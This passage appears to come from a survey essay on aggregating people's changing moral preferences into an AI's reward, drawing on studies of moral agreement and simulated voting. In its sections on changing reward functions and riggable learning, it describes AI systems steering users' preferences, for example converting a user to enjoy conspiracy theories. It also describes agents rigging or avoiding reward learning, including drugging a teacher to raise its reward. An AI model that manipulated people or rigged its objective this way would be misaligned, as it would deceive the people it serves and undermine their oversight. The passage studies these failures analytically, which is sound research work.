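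Pettigrew leaves largely open how much weight each of a person's past, present and future selves should get, but thinks it reasonable to give more to selves whose values and memories resemble one's present ones. He applies this to Fernando, who can irrevocably commit a tenth of his pension to charity. Fernando wants to do so now, but knows that in retirement he will prefer to spend the money on portraits of himself and his pets. Pettigrew would have Fernando act on his present values. Burri replies with the case of Fernanda, who wants portraits now and will want to give to charity later. By the same reasoning, she should commit the money to portraits, though her later values seem morally better. Burri suggests that one could give better values more weight, which is a sensible remedy for Fernanda but doesn't help a population that is voting to find out which values are better.

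### Eight definitions of an AI aligned with a changing person

Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, study the same choice when an AI can affect which self comes next. In their model, a person moves between cognitive states, each with its own reward function, and the AI's actions can cause these moves. Bob, for instance, doesn't want to see conspiracy theories. The first time the AI shows him one, the reward is −100 by his original standard, but seeing it turns him into someone who enjoys them, so each later showing has a reward of +100 by his new standard. By the third showing, the total is positive. Derek is the opposite case, because his greatest ambition is to become a poet but he will hate being one.

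| Definition of alignment | Whose standard counts | What it permits |
|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The person at each moment, for that moment | Converting Bob, if there is time for it to pay off |
| Final reward | The person at the end, for everything | Converting Bob even if only one step remains |
| Initial reward | The person at the start, for everything | Freezing Bob's views, or making Derek an unhappy poet |
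| Natural shifts | The person as they would have become without the AI | Some unwanted influence, such as pushing Derek into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | The person at each moment, if the AI leaves their development unchanged | Often nothing but inaction |
| Myopic reward | The person now, for the next step only | Clickbait that costs the reader's trust later |
| Privileged reward | A single standard that the designer considers correct | Whatever that standard favours, even if it leads the person to abandon it |
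| ParetoUD | Every version the person could become, none of whom may lose compared with inaction | Often nothing but inaction |

Carroll and colleagues conclude that all eight either risk harmful influence or are too cautious. They also point out that the same numbers could describe an AI coaxing a reluctant Bob into a love of reading, which would look like education. No formula that uses only the rewards can distinguish the two cases.

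CEV is a privileged standard in this sense. It consults an idealised voter, who would reject Bob's conversion if it rested on false beliefs but could still welcome a change that the present voter fears. This is attractive, but someone has to define the idealisation. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) adds that preferences have several layers, that it is unclear which layer has authority, and that people form some preferences by interacting with the AI itself. An AI that helped voters reflect would then help create the preferences it was trying to discover.

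ParetoUD (UD stands for "unambiguous desirability") comes closest to requiring consent from both the earlier and later versions of a voter. Light draws from the river fail it because the earlier farmers lose by their own standard. But ParetoUD can still allow improvement. Suppose the farmers share a well that runs dry if everyone draws heavily, for an outcome of (0.4, 0.3, 0.2), while light draws by everyone bring (0.5, 0.3, 0.8). If changing the weights to (0.5, 0.2, 0.3) leads everyone to draw lightly, the score rises from 0.34 to 0.52 by the old weights and from 0.32 to 0.55 by the new, so the farmers would approve the change both before and after it. Their approval at both times is much stronger evidence than a later vote alone, but the two versions agree only where their interests overlap.

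### Steering what voters will come to want

If an AI's reward will be whatever the population ends up wanting, the AI does best when people end up wanting something easy to provide. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this danger with a child who adopts whichever career a parent recommends. Banking brings a reward of 10 and medicine a reward of 1. The child knows that its mother will say "banker" and its father "doctor", so it asks its mother. It has chosen its own goal while appearing to learn it. Armstrong and colleagues call such a learning process riggable.

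Riggable learning can lead an agent to accept a guaranteed loss. Suppose asking the mother lowers the child's reward by 1 whichever career is right. The child still asks her, because it would then get 9, compared with 1 after asking its father. Yet asking the father would have scored higher, whichever goal is used to judge the choice. Riggable learning can also lead an agent to avoid learning. In a simulation on a small grid, an agent that knew both parents would say "doctor" kept away from them, stayed officially undecided and went straight for the banker's money.

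The condition that rules this out, unriggability, is that the agent can't change the reward function it expects to end up with, averaged over the possibilities. For any two plans of action $\pi_1$ and $\pi_2$, from any point in the process,

$$E[R \mid \pi_1] = E[R \mid \pi_2]$$

where $R$ is the reward function finally learned. The agent may become more certain, as a juror does when hearing evidence, but it can't shift the odds in a direction it likes.

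Even this leaves a loophole. Suppose a coin toss decides which side an agent plays at chess, and the agent will normally want its own side to win. Before the toss, it can arrange to want the other side to win instead. The odds that it will want White to win are still one half, but it now only has to lose, which is far easier. Armstrong and colleagues therefore define a stronger condition, uninfluenceability. Facts outside the agent's control must determine the reward, and the agent's actions only help to reveal those facts. One way to achieve this is to tell the agent to pursue whatever reward people would have written down if they had never switched the agent on.

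An AI that ran a population's votes could follow the same instruction and be guided by how people would have voted without it. That would remove the incentive to steer the vote, but the AI would also have to ignore anything voters learned from it, including good arguments. The instruction also fits badly with repeated voting, since Armstrong and colleagues warn that a process people can modify while it runs will almost certainly be riggable. A commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning*, a post that explains the paper, argues that an agent whose reward is fixed as the amount its teacher smiles meets the condition, because it can't steer what it learns, but still has an incentive to drug the teacher. Similarly, an AI with no incentive to steer the vote could still harm the voters.

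### Where repeated votes lead

Whether the votes ever settle depends partly on how meta-preferences relate to ordinary preferences. Meta-preferences may be the source of the preferences below them. In that case the same mind produces every level, and the aim is to find a fixed point, meaning weights that would lead the mind to choose those same weights. Or meta-preferences may be corrections to existing preferences. A person who thinks they are too selfish adjusts a little, then adjusts the adjustment by less, and so on until the changes are negligible.

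The difference shows in the weight on own gain over a series of votes.

| What each vote does | Start | After three votes | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves halfway to 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.425 | 0.4 |
| Moves halfway to 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.375 | 0.4 |
| Subtracts 0.1, then 0.05, then 0.025, and so on | 0.6 | 0.425 | 0.4 |
| Subtracts 0.1, then 0.05, then 0.025, and so on | 0.3 | 0.125 | 0.1 |
| Moves halfway to 0.8 from above 0.5, or to 0.2 from below | 0.6 | 0.775 | 0.8 |
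| Moves halfway to 0.8 from above 0.5, or to 0.2 from below | 0.4 | 0.225 | 0.2 |
| Subtracts 0.05 every time | 0.6 | 0.45 | 0, when nothing is left to cut |

If a voter's meta-preferences, their preferences about what to prefer, generate their other preferences, there may be one fixed point or several, each a set of values the voter would still endorse on reflection. An interviewer who asks about logic and consistency might lead someone to want explicit reasoning to govern them, while questions about love and joy might lead the same person to a very different but equally stable view. If meta-preferences instead make smaller and smaller corrections to preferences, every voter's values eventually settle, but voters who start with different values may still differ at the end. If the corrections never shrink, the voter's values keep drifting.

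A population that starts at 0.6 goes through the same numbers in the first and third rows. Someone who watched only that population couldn't tell whether everybody would end at 0.4 or only those who started at 0.6. This is another reason to vary the starting population as well as the scenarios.

Many meta-preferences are also conditional, as *Conditional meta-preferences* points out. People may want to adopt a philosophical position if they hear a very convincing argument for it, or to drop a cause if it leads to disaster. Here too, the candidate for a lasting principle is the rule that sets the weights. Other conditions depend on what other people believe. Someone may want to keep a belief against strong evidence but give it up if most of their friends do. A few early converts can then lead a whole group to change its mind, and whoever decides which votes to announce first can influence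 what the group ends up believing.

### A jury that changes with the times

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (Freedman, 2026) gives a working procedure for representing a changing electorate. A program first learns a small set of reward functions, called the basis, that captures how a population's preferences vary. It models each person as a list of weights on this basis. Some of these models form a jury, which votes on an AI's candidate answers as in virtual democracy. When values shift, new people answer a few questions, and the program fits new weights to their answers while keeping the basis fixed. This takes far fewer resources than retraining the AI.

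Freedman tested this with simulated people from the 16th, 20th and 21st centuries. The basis was six moral concerns from a modern questionnaire: care, equality, proportionality, loyalty, authority and purity. Freedman set the typical weights for each century by hand. Three quarters of the 16th-century group were traditionalists, whose weights averaged −1.0 on equality and 1.2 on purity. In the 21st-century group, 70 per cent were progressives, averaging 1.2 on equality and −0.6 on purity. The fitted models ranked pairs of answers as the simulated people would in 86 to 91 per cent of cases.

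Juries of 30 then chose among answers to questions about gender equality, marriage and witchcraft. When all the jurors came from one century, four voting rules agreed on the most frequent winner in seven of nine cases. When the jurors came from all three centuries, the rules agreed on only one of the three questions. For gender equality and marriage, plurality voting and instant runoff most often elected the 16th-century jury's favourite. The Borda count and Copeland's method, which elects the option that wins the most one-to-one contests, most often elected the 20th-century jury's favourite. The 21st-century jury's favourite won under none of the rules. So even when past and present voters have equal shares of the jury, their influence depends on the voting rule.

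Freedman also proposes a sliding window, in which only jurors from the last $\omega$ rounds serve. If the population's values move by at most $\delta$ per round, old jurors add at most

$$\frac{(\omega - 1)\,\delta}{2}$$

to the distance between the jury and the present population, because the average juror is $(\omega-1)/2$ rounds out of date. Errors in fitting the weights and in sampling jurors come on top. A shorter window keeps the jury more current but leaves it smaller, and so less representative.

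These results show how the procedure behaves, but they aren't evidence of how morality changed, because Freedman chose the changes. The fixed basis is also a serious restriction. Jurors can care more or less about the six concerns, but if people came to care about a seventh, their new weights could represent it only as a mixture of the old six. Someone would then have to learn a new basis, the demanding step the method is meant to avoid.

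### Moral progress and corruption

Freedman wants to prevent lock-in, in which AI systems hold a society to outdated values. If the researchers who met at Dartmouth in 1956 to study artificial intelligence had succeeded and given it the values of their time, Freedman argues, people today would find those values repressive. Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, model how this could happen. Each person learns from their surroundings at a rate $w$, while an AI assistant pulls them with strength $\alpha$ towards its record of their values. The record updates at a rate $\lambda$. If the best values for the surroundings drift steadily, the person ends up behind by

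$$\frac{\alpha + \lambda}{\lambda w}$$

steps of drift. With the default settings of 0.1 for $\alpha$ and $\lambda$ and 0.05 for $w$, that is 40 steps, compared with 20 without an assistant. Raising $\lambda$ to 0.5 reduces the lag to 24.

This is a good argument for frequent updating if the surroundings reward better values over time, but the model doesn't include that assumption. Its "best" values are those that work well in present conditions, and Tomašev and colleagues note that resisting social change can sometimes be a moral necessity. In a society that was becoming crueler, the people slowest to adapt would be the ones worth hearing. Freedman's jury also doesn't distinguish improvement from decline, since the method works equally well on data from an earlier or later period.

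Even small changes in moral judgement are hard to classify. Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, asked people which of two hypothetical patients should receive a kidney, and repeated some pairs. Over periods of up to two weeks, 404 participants changed their answers to the same pair about 6 to 20 per cent of the time on average, and more often for difficult pairs. Some people gradually relied on fewer features of the patients, which may have been because they had worked out what mattered to them or because they were tired. Keswani and colleagues conclude that choices alone can't show which explanation is right, so an organiser would also need people's reasons.

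The example of 1956 has a similar weakness. It persuades present readers because they already hold the later values, so their approval comes after the fact. Their confidence may well be justified, but it needs a different basis, such as arguments that people in 1956 could have recognised as good or facts that those people had wrong.

A population could guard against corruption without stopping all change by leaving a random tenth of its members on the old weights for a trial period and having both groups judge the same outcomes. If both approved, as with the well, contentment could not explain it, since the unchanged tenth would still complain about the drought after the others switched to total contentment. If the groups disagreed, as over the river, the trial would not settle the moral question, but it would keep some people who could still want to go back. Those people would need the power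 to reverse the change, because the contented majority would never use it.

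## How far people agree across situations and cultures

A, B and C give harm avoidance weights of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, so all three would say that it matters. If they voted on that weight alone, they would raise it from 0 to 0.1 by 3 to 0 and from 0.1 to 0.3 by 2 to 1, but would reject a rise to 0.6 by 2 to 1. Agreement that a principle matters guarantees only the smallest weight that any voter gives it. To go higher, voters must also agree on how much the principle should count relative to everything else. Studies of moral agreement among real people, some of them very large, have found much more agreement about which principles matter than about how much weight each should get.

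### Forty million decisions about crashes

*The Moral Machine experiment* (Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, 2018) reports 39.61 million Moral Machine decisions from 233 countries and territories, more than twice the 18 million that Noothigattu and colleagues had used. In each crash, the two groups of possible victims could differ in nine ways, including their size, age, gender, fitness and social status, and whether they were crossing legally. Several of these usually varied at once, so the researchers could estimate how much each mattered relative to the others.

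The strongest preferences were for sparing humans over pets, more lives over fewer, and the young over the old. Users chose the younger group about three times in four, giving the young a 49-point higher chance of being spared. Nearly half a million users also reported their gender, age, education, income, politics and religion. These traits made little difference, and none reversed any preference. For instance, men and women both favoured sparing women, though women did so more strongly.

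The strength of the preferences varied more from country to country. Awad and colleagues grouped 130 countries by their answers and found three clusters: a Western one, an Eastern one that included Japan, Indonesia and Saudi Arabia, and a Southern one that was mostly Latin America and places with French influence. The Eastern cluster had a much weaker preference for sparing the young. The Southern cluster had a weaker preference for sparing humans over pets and a stronger one for sparing women and the fit. Only two preferences were about equally strong in all three clusters: sparing pedestrians over passengers and sparing people crossing legally. Neither was among the three strongest worldwide.

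Even those two may vary between countries. Users in poorer countries with weaker legal institutions were more tolerant of people crossing illegally. A later survey, *Personal ethical settings for driverless cars and the utility paradox* (2022), found that Japanese respondents gave pedestrians much higher priority than British ones did. The paper suggests that lower car ownership in Japan may be one reason. If so, some respondents were favoring their own safety.

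These differences matter only when principles conflict. Suppose people in one country would save a child over up to two old people, while people in another would save a child over up to four. Both groups want to save the young and to save more lives, and they agree about most crashes. But they disagree about whether to save one child or three old people. We can't tell from the clusters how often such disagreements would occur, because the researchers put all nine preferences on a common scale before grouping the countries. A preference that barely varied around the world could therefore affect the grouping as much as one that varied a lot.

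The users chose to take part, and only 27 per cent of those who gave their details were women. Awad and colleagues think their sample resembles the internet-connected people interested in driverless cars. Such people probably have more in common across borders than other people in their countries do, so the results may overstate how far the world agrees. But people in countries culturally closer to the United States, as measured by the World Values Survey, also gave answers on the website that were closer to Americans' answers, which suggests that the national differences are real.

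### Adding "treat them equally" to the ballot

Germany's ethics commission on automated driving proposed in 2017 that cars should never distinguish between people by age or other personal features. That rule conflicts with one of the strongest preferences in the Moral Machine data, but the website never let users vote for it. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) tested whether leaving out that option affected the results. They asked 2,352 people in the United States and Britain which of two groups cars should be programmed to save, and gave about half of them a third option, to treat both groups equally. Of the people who had to choose between men and women, 87.7 per cent chose to save women, but 97.9 per cent of those who could choose equal treatment did so.

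The two results are compatible. When two groups differ in only one respect, a forced choice shows which group a person prefers but not how strongly. Someone who gives gender a weight of 0.001 will save the women every time, just as someone who gives it a weight of 0.5 will. A large majority in a forced choice can therefore come from people who think the feature should hardly count.

In a reply published with the criticism, the Moral Machine team objected that the third option sounded attractive because it was the only one that didn't mention killing. They argued that an equally accurate version would have the car "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people". Bigman and Gray had already tried a more neutral wording, in which the car decides whom to save and whom to kill without considering personal features. Most people still wanted cars to ignore gender, fitness and status, but support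 for equal treatment fell by 16 to 27 points on half of the questions. A small majority (53.1 per cent) now preferred to spare people who obeyed the law.

The team also had unpublished data from 585,531 users who had set a slider for each of the nine preferences after making their decisions. The midpoint, which meant equal treatment, was the most common answer for gender and fitness, but not for age or lawfulness. Users had favoured high-status people in the dilemmas but then chose equality on the social status slider. The sliders started at positions estimated from each user's own decisions, which may have influenced the final settings, though the pattern was the same among users who had moved the relevant slider.

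Of the preferences tested with all three methods, only the one for saving more lives was clearly favoured each time. The preference for saving the young was strong in the dilemmas and on the sliders, but about 80 per cent of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted children and elderly people treated equally when given that option. A population could therefore vote the same way about age in a hundred scenarios, then vote differently once equal treatment was added as an option.

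### The trolley problem in 42 countries

The same website had a section on the trolley problem, a family of thought experiments about killing one person to save five. In the "switch" version, a man can divert a runaway trolley onto another track, where it will kill one worker instead of five. In the "loop" version, the diverted trolley would loop back and hit the five if the one worker's body didn't stop it. In the "footbridge" version, the man can save the five only by pushing a large man in front of the trolley.

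Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020), in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, analysed the answers of 70,000 people, with at least 200 from each country. On average, 81 per cent would sacrifice the one person in the switch version, 72 per cent in the loop version and 51 per cent in the footbridge version. Support followed this order in every country. Respondents in all 42 countries therefore tended to find the killing harder to justify in the footbridge version, whether because it involves force or because it uses a person's body as a tool.

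All the countries rank switch, loop and footbridge in the same order, but they agree much less on how far apart the cases are. The gap between switch and loop was small and fairly similar in the countries with the largest samples, but the gap between loop and footbridge varied widely. Overall willingness to sacrifice someone also varied, and was much lower in China and Japan than in the United States. Average support for pushing the man was 51 per cent, so a vote on it would pass in some countries and fail in others.

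Part of the variation may come from social pressure against endorsing the sacrifice. Support for sacrifice was higher in countries where people can easily make new friends and leave old ones, with correlations of 0.56 to 0.67 across the 23 countries with data. Earlier experiments, mostly in the West, had found that people trust someone less for endorsing the sacrifice, and losing a friend's trust matters more where friends are hard to replace. A secret ballot could bring different countries' results closer together if people are merely hiding an unpopular view, but not if the pressure has changed what they believe. The sample was also limited, since Awad and colleagues estimate that a third of participants were young, college-educated men.

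### Seven rules in sixty societies

Internet surveys miss most of the cultures that anthropologists have described. In *Is It Good to Cooperate?*, Curry, Mullins and Whitehouse (2019) used an archive of those descriptions to examine 60 societies from around the world. They searched 3,460 paragraphs for moral attitudes to seven kinds of cooperative behaviour: helping family, helping one's group, returning favours, being brave, respecting superiors, dividing disputed resources and respecting property. The list resembles the common code that Hutchins expects selfish agents to negotiate, and the theory behind it, that moral rules are solutions to problems of cooperation, is also similar.

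Curry and colleagues found 962 cases, and in 961 of them people regarded the behaviour as good. The exception came from the Chuuk, a Pacific island people who could admire open theft as a sign of dominance, though other passages showed that they also valued respect for property. This is strong evidence that certain rules matter almost everywhere, but the researchers could record only whether a society held a value, not how strongly. Their impression was that some societies put family before the group while others did the reverse, and that some demanded revenge where others put the group's harmony first.

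The philosopher David Wong illustrates the problem in a comment published with the paper. Confucius taught that a son should not report his father for stealing a sheep, while the later Confucian Xunzi taught that a son should follow what is right rather than his father. Both thinkers valued family loyalty and justice. Wong doubts that every serious conflict between such values has a single correct resolution.

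Supporters of the voting procedure mention fairness and harm avoidance more often than any other principles, but both do surprisingly badly in this study. Fairness appeared in only nine of the 60 societies, though that count is probably too low because it covered only the division of resources that people might otherwise have fought over. The coders found plenty of praise for sharing but usually left it out, since they often couldn't tell whether people were sharing with relatives, friends or strangers. An independent coder who included such passages marked 148 cases of fairness that the other two coders had not.

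People who all value fairness may also mean different things by it. The psychologists Kristopher Smith and Robert Kurzban describe an experiment in which one player did three times as much work as another and then split the pay. The player who did more work thought pay in proportion to work was fairer, while the other thought equal shares were. Both might vote for a reward change that gave "fairness" more weight, then disagree when someone had to specify what the feature measured.

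Harm avoidance wasn't on the list. Paul Bloom, another psychologist, objects that punching a stranger in the face would probably count as wrong anywhere, and that even babies seem to disapprove of hitting. Curry and colleagues reply that whether harm is wrong depends on its purpose. They expect people to approve of harm in punishment and self-defence, and to regard some harm between rival groups as morally neutral. If they are right, a general weight on harm avoidance would be a poor candidate for a universal principle, because it would count a just punishment as a loss. A narrower feature, such as unprovoked harm to members of one's own group, might win wider support but would not protect outsiders.

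*Moral universals* (Alfano, Cheong and Curry, 2024) extended the work to 256 societies by using a computer to count words associated with each rule. Curry worked on both papers, so this is not an independent replication.

| Rule | 60 societies, human coders | Same 60, computer | 256 societies, computer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Help family | 78% | 88% | 80% |
| Help one's group | 73% | 95% | 90% |
| Return favours | 72% | 88% | 74% |
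| Be brave | 53% | 92% | 81% |
| Respect superiors | 58% | 92% | 84% |
| Divide disputed resources | 15% | 58% | 47% |
| Respect property | 90% | 85% | 78% |

The computer found most of the rules in most societies, but it also reported many that weren't there. For helping family, it picked out 110 of the 138 paragraphs that human coders had marked, along with 469 that they hadn't. Its figure for bravery isn't directly comparable because it also counted generosity. Alfano and colleagues argue that the computer probably overcounts by about the same amount everywhere, so the rules should be roughly as common in the new societies as in the original 60. That is plausible, but it depends on the old and new descriptions being similar.

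The method still can't measure how much weight a society gives each rule. Each rule has its own list of words, and the lists differ in length and in how common their words are, so the researchers couldn't compare how often two rules came up within one society. Spot checks also found some apparent exceptions. The !Kung of southern Africa attach no value to fighting and regard violent or proud men as misfits, and several peoples admire daring thefts, especially from outsiders. *Universality and Cultural Diversity in Moral Reasoning and Judgment* (2021) adds that the theory neglects disgust, which leads people in many cultures to condemn acts as impure.

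### Agreement on which arguments are relevant

People can also agree on what a dispute is about without agreeing on the answer. *Different Populations Agree on Which Moral Arguments Underlie Which Opinions* (2021) asked people in the United States, Britain, Israel and Brazil which kinds of moral argument applied to each side of a range of public questions. The populations largely agreed. Such agreement would help a population decide which features to include in its reward, but not how much weight to give each one.

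Kumar and Jurgens (2025), in *Are Rules Meant to be Broken?*, came closer to measuring how much weight people give to different principles. They asked speakers of Arabic, Chinese, English, Hindi, Russian and Spanish to respond to moral dilemmas and rate from 1 to 5 how far their choices reflected each of four ethical principles. All six groups rated good character highly. Arabic and Hindi speakers also gave high ratings to people's rights, Spanish speakers to the good of the majority, and Russian speakers to following rules.

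Participants also chose each of the two available actions about equally often across all the dilemmas, which Kumar and Jurgens took as a sign of varied preferences. But the totals could be the same if everyone agreed on every dilemma, favouring the first action in half of them and the second in the other half. The ratings are better evidence of disagreement, although speakers of different languages may use a five-point scale differently.

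### Choosing a principle for a group

Experiments that make people choose between conflicting principles avoid some of these problems. Laura Weidinger and colleagues published one in 2023 that tested the veil of ignorance. Participants played a game with three computer players in which each player gathered wood on their own land. Some had far more trees than others. Participants chose the principle an AI assistant would follow. It could either concentrate on the densest woods, which would produce the most wood overall, or help the worst-off players.

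In five studies with 2,508 participants, people who didn't know which land they would get were more likely to choose help for the worst-off than people who did know. They also mentioned fairness more often when explaining their choice, and neither their politics nor their attitude to risk adequately explained the result. When participants later learned their position and could choose again, those who had first chosen without knowing it were more likely to keep their choice, even when changing it would have benefited them.

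This is some of the best evidence that a veil can produce choices that last after it is lifted. It also bears on how much weight people give the worst-off, since helping them reduced the total. But people chose between two fixed principles, so each choice showed only which one they preferred at the stakes in the game. To find the weight, an experimenter would have to increase the reduction in the total step by step until people switched. The veil also changed how many people favored each principle, but it didn't produce unanimity like the 100-to-0 vote among identical calculators.

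In 2022, Raphael Koster and colleagues had people vote on rules for sharing money. Players in groups of four received unequal amounts, and each decided how much to put into a common pool, which then grew. They tried two schemes for paying out the pool and voted for the one they preferred. The researchers had trained an AI system to design a scheme that would win such votes, and its scheme beat the ones people had proposed.

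In a simple example of the schemes, one player starts with 10 and the other three with 2 each. The three poorer players put everything they have into the pool, which grows by 60 per cent.

| How the pool is shared | Rich player puts in 2: rich / each poor player gets | Rich player puts in 10: rich / each poor player gets |
|---|---|---|
| Equally | 3.2 / 3.2 | 6.4 / 6.4 |
| By the amount put in | 3.2 / 3.2 | 16 / 3.2 |
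| By the fraction of one's money put in | 0.8 / 4 | 6.4 / 6.4 |

The AI system's scheme was similar to the one in the bottom row, but harsher on rich players who contributed only a small share of their money. They got almost nothing from the pool unless they contributed about half of what they had. The scheme made up for some of the initial inequality and discouraged free riding, which many people would call fair.

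The vote can't show that people chose sharing by fraction because it was fair. If all four players in the example care only about money, sharing by fraction still beats sharing by amount 3 to 1. Suppose instead that three players start with 10 and one with 2, and everyone contributes everything. Sharing by amount then pays each rich player 16, while sharing by fraction pays 12.8, so selfish voters choose sharing by amount 3 to 1. An AI system trained to win elections will learn what suits the majority, and in this game the design determined who was in the majority. For sharing by fraction to count as a lasting principle, it would also have to win in groups where most players are rich.

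### Judging whether someone has become wiser

The closest study to a vote on reward changes is probably Oliver Klingefjord, Ryan Lowe and Joe Edelman's 2024 work on the "moral graph". They asked a representative sample of 500 Americans how ChatGPT should answer three divisive questions, including a request for advice about abortion. A chatbot interviewed participants to help them get past slogans and describe the values behind their answers, in terms of what a person with those values would pay attention to. Someone might begin with "pro-life" or "pro-choice" and end up describing the kind of support that helps a frightened young woman think clearly.

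Participants then read short stories about a person who had moved from one value to another, and judged whether the person had become wiser. Each value is a point in the graph, and each change that enough people considered wise is an arrow from the old value to the new one. In each kind of situation, the AI should follow the values that the arrows point to most strongly. Participants voted on whether a change of values was an improvement, much as A, B and C do when they compare two lists of weights.

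Unlike ordinary voters, participants judged a change in somebody else, so they had nothing to gain from their answer. They were also asked about wisdom, which made it harder to vote for a value merely because it was their own. About 89 per cent felt that the process represented them well, and 89 per cent thought the final graph was fair even if it didn't rank their own value as the wisest. Values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had themselves sought advice about abortion, often ranked at the top, although those people had no extra votes.

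But a language model wrote the stories, and a story in which someone explains how they outgrew an old value favors the new one. A fairer test would show some participants the same change in reverse and count how many still saw growth. The participants were also all American, and they had nothing to lose from the changes they judged, which were about how one should give advice. A vote to give one's own income less weight would be a harder test. Majority votes on these changes could also form a cycle, as votes on weights can.

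### Accepting a procedure despite disagreement

People may not need to agree on weights if they will accept the outcome of a fair process when it goes against them. A survey of about 1,000 American online workers tested whether they would. The respondents disagreed about moral questions. For example, about 20 per cent strongly agreed that early abortion is immoral, while about 45 per cent strongly disagreed. Most of those who didn't consider it immoral said good evidence that the fetus was conscious wouldn't change their minds. More than 80 per cent of respondents thought they were unlikely to change their view on a given moral question within ten years.

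The same people were much more open about which procedures could produce good social policy. The survey listed seven, including democracy, expert debate, long thought, and going by whatever most people consent to. Respondents imagined a future society in which everyone was well educated, well meaning and cleverer than anyone today. On average, they agreed that every procedure except going by what one's friends and family think would produce good policy there, even if it led to the opposite of their own view on abortion.

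This is encouraging, but respondents were asked about each procedure separately and could approve of all seven. The procedures would often give different answers, so a population would still have to choose among them. People also tend to agree with whatever statement they are given in a survey. And most respondents expected each procedure to move society towards their own opinions. This expectation was only moderately related to their approval, with correlations below 0.5, so it can't fully explain why they approved. Still, it is much easier for people to imagine a procedure going against them than to accept the result when it does.

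### Unsteady answers

All these figures would mean less if people's answers changed from week to week. In the kidney experiments they sometimes did, and some of the change was probably random error. If every answer has a one-in-ten chance of departing from a person's settled view, two answers to the same question will differ

$$2 \times 0.1 \times 0.9 = 18\%$$

of the time. Errors like these don't reverse the result in a large population, but they do shrink majorities. If 66 per cent truly support a reward change, only 62.8 per cent will vote for it, since a tenth of supporters vote against it by mistake and a tenth of opponents vote for it. A change that deserved to pass under a 64 per cent rule would fail. Even a unanimous population would appear to be split 90 to 10.

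Framing is more dangerous than random error because it shifts many people's answers in the same direction. Asking more people, or asking them more often, averages out careless answers but does not correct for leaving "treat them equally" off the ballot. An organiser would have to vary the wording as deliberately as the scenarios and report the results for each version separately.

People sometimes change their moral judgments for reasons other than error or framing. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 members of the American public about who should get a kidney. Four changed an opinion during the interview, which suggests that they were still working out what they thought. Six were unsure of some decisions, and a few said that more information about the patients might change their minds. The sample is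 too small to show how common this is, but the interviews show that a single yes or no can leave out this kind of uncertainty.

Participants disagreed about how much the patients' features mattered, and even about which ones were relevant. For half of them, a feature didn't count steadily more as it increased. A person might ignore age, for instance, until a patient is over 70, or care whether a patient has any children but not how many. No fixed weight on age or number of children can express either view. A population of such people would have to vote on the thresholds before it could vote on the weights, and people who agreed on every weight could still disagree about the thresholds.

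## What simulated populations have shown

The programmer of a simulation can read what each agent wants from its reward weights and rerun a vote as often as necessary. No published simulation appears to have let a population vote on its own weights in many scenarios. Several have run parts of this procedure, and their results depend heavily on what the designers fixed beforehand.

### Drivers voting on a traffic light's reward

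Suppose a program controls the lights where two one-way roads cross. If it is rewarded for causing few stops, it learns to keep one road green forever, so cars on the other road stop once and never move again. If it is rewarded for short waits, it switches constantly, so nearly everyone has to stop. In *Dynamic Value Alignment Through Preference Aggregation of Multiple Objectives*, Korecki, Dailisan and Carissimo (2023) let simulated drivers choose between these rewards. Every five seconds, the drivers approaching the crossing voted for either fewer stops or shorter waits for everybody, not just themselves.

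Under majority voting, the more popular reward got all the weight. Under proportional voting, a 60–40 split gave the two rewards weights of 0.6 and 0.4. Suppose 60 per cent of drivers want fewer stops and 40 per cent want shorter waits. Keeping the lights as they are scores 0.55 for fewer stops and 0.1 for shorter waits, while switching them scores 0.45 and 0.9. Majority voting would keep the lights as they are. Proportional voting gives 0.37 for keeping them and 0.63 for switching, so the lights switch, because the minority has much more at stake.

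Both methods avoided the endless red light. Korecki and colleagues ran each method 100 times at six levels of traffic. Proportional voting did better than the other method at four levels and equally well at a fifth. At the busiest level, it caused fewer stops but longer waits. The comparison depends on the units, because the formula that puts the scores on a common scale turns a gap of 1 point into 0.73 against 0.27, and a gap of 4 points into 0.98 against 0.02. Measuring waits in smaller units would give more influence to the drivers who care about waiting.

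The drivers voted on the program's reward but could not change their own preferences. The designers chose the two rewards and made half of the drivers prefer each one, so the vote shifted only when different cars reached the crossing. A driver stuck at a red light voted again every five seconds, so the program's earlier decisions helped determine who voted later. The paper opens with an example in which drivers who value low emissions get stuck on the blocked road and start to care about waiting instead. Korecki and colleagues leave drivers whose preferences can change to future work.

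### Voting under three kinds of government

Dizaji (2024), in *A Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning Study of Evolution of Communication and Teaching*, compared three systems of government, but the agents voted on building materials, not rewards. Six agents gathered wood, stone, iron and soil, traded them, built houses and paid taxes, which were used to make the materials more plentiful. In the "Full-Libertarian" system, each agent's ranking of the materials decided how its own taxes were spent. In the middle system, a Borda count combined everyone's rankings. In the "Full-Utilitarian" system, a central planner chose the ranking without a vote. The planner also set tax rates in all three systems to pursue a goal Dizaji had chosen, such as equality multiplied by productivity.

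In Dizaji's simulations, agents could build houses together if they learned to use the same letters for the materials. They developed this common language fastest in the system without a vote. This is weak evidence against voting, since Dizaji ran each setting only once and calls the results tentative.

Dizaji also looked for signs of fairness by fitting a standard formula from economics to the rewards that agents had earned:

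$$r_i = e_i - \frac{\alpha_i}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(e_j - e_i, 0) - \frac{\beta_i}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\max(e_i - e_j, 0)$$

Here $r_i$ is agent $i$'s reward, $e_i$ is a running total of its recent rewards, and $N$ is the number of agents. In economics, $\alpha_i$ measures how much someone dislikes having less than others, and $\beta_i$ how much they dislike having more. But these agents learned from their own rewards throughout, and those rewards didn't penalise inequality. A high $\beta_i$ therefore describes a pattern in what they earned, and doesn't show that they had come to care about equality. As language became more aligned, $\beta_i$ fell in one version of the game and rose in the other.

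### Agents that choose their own weights

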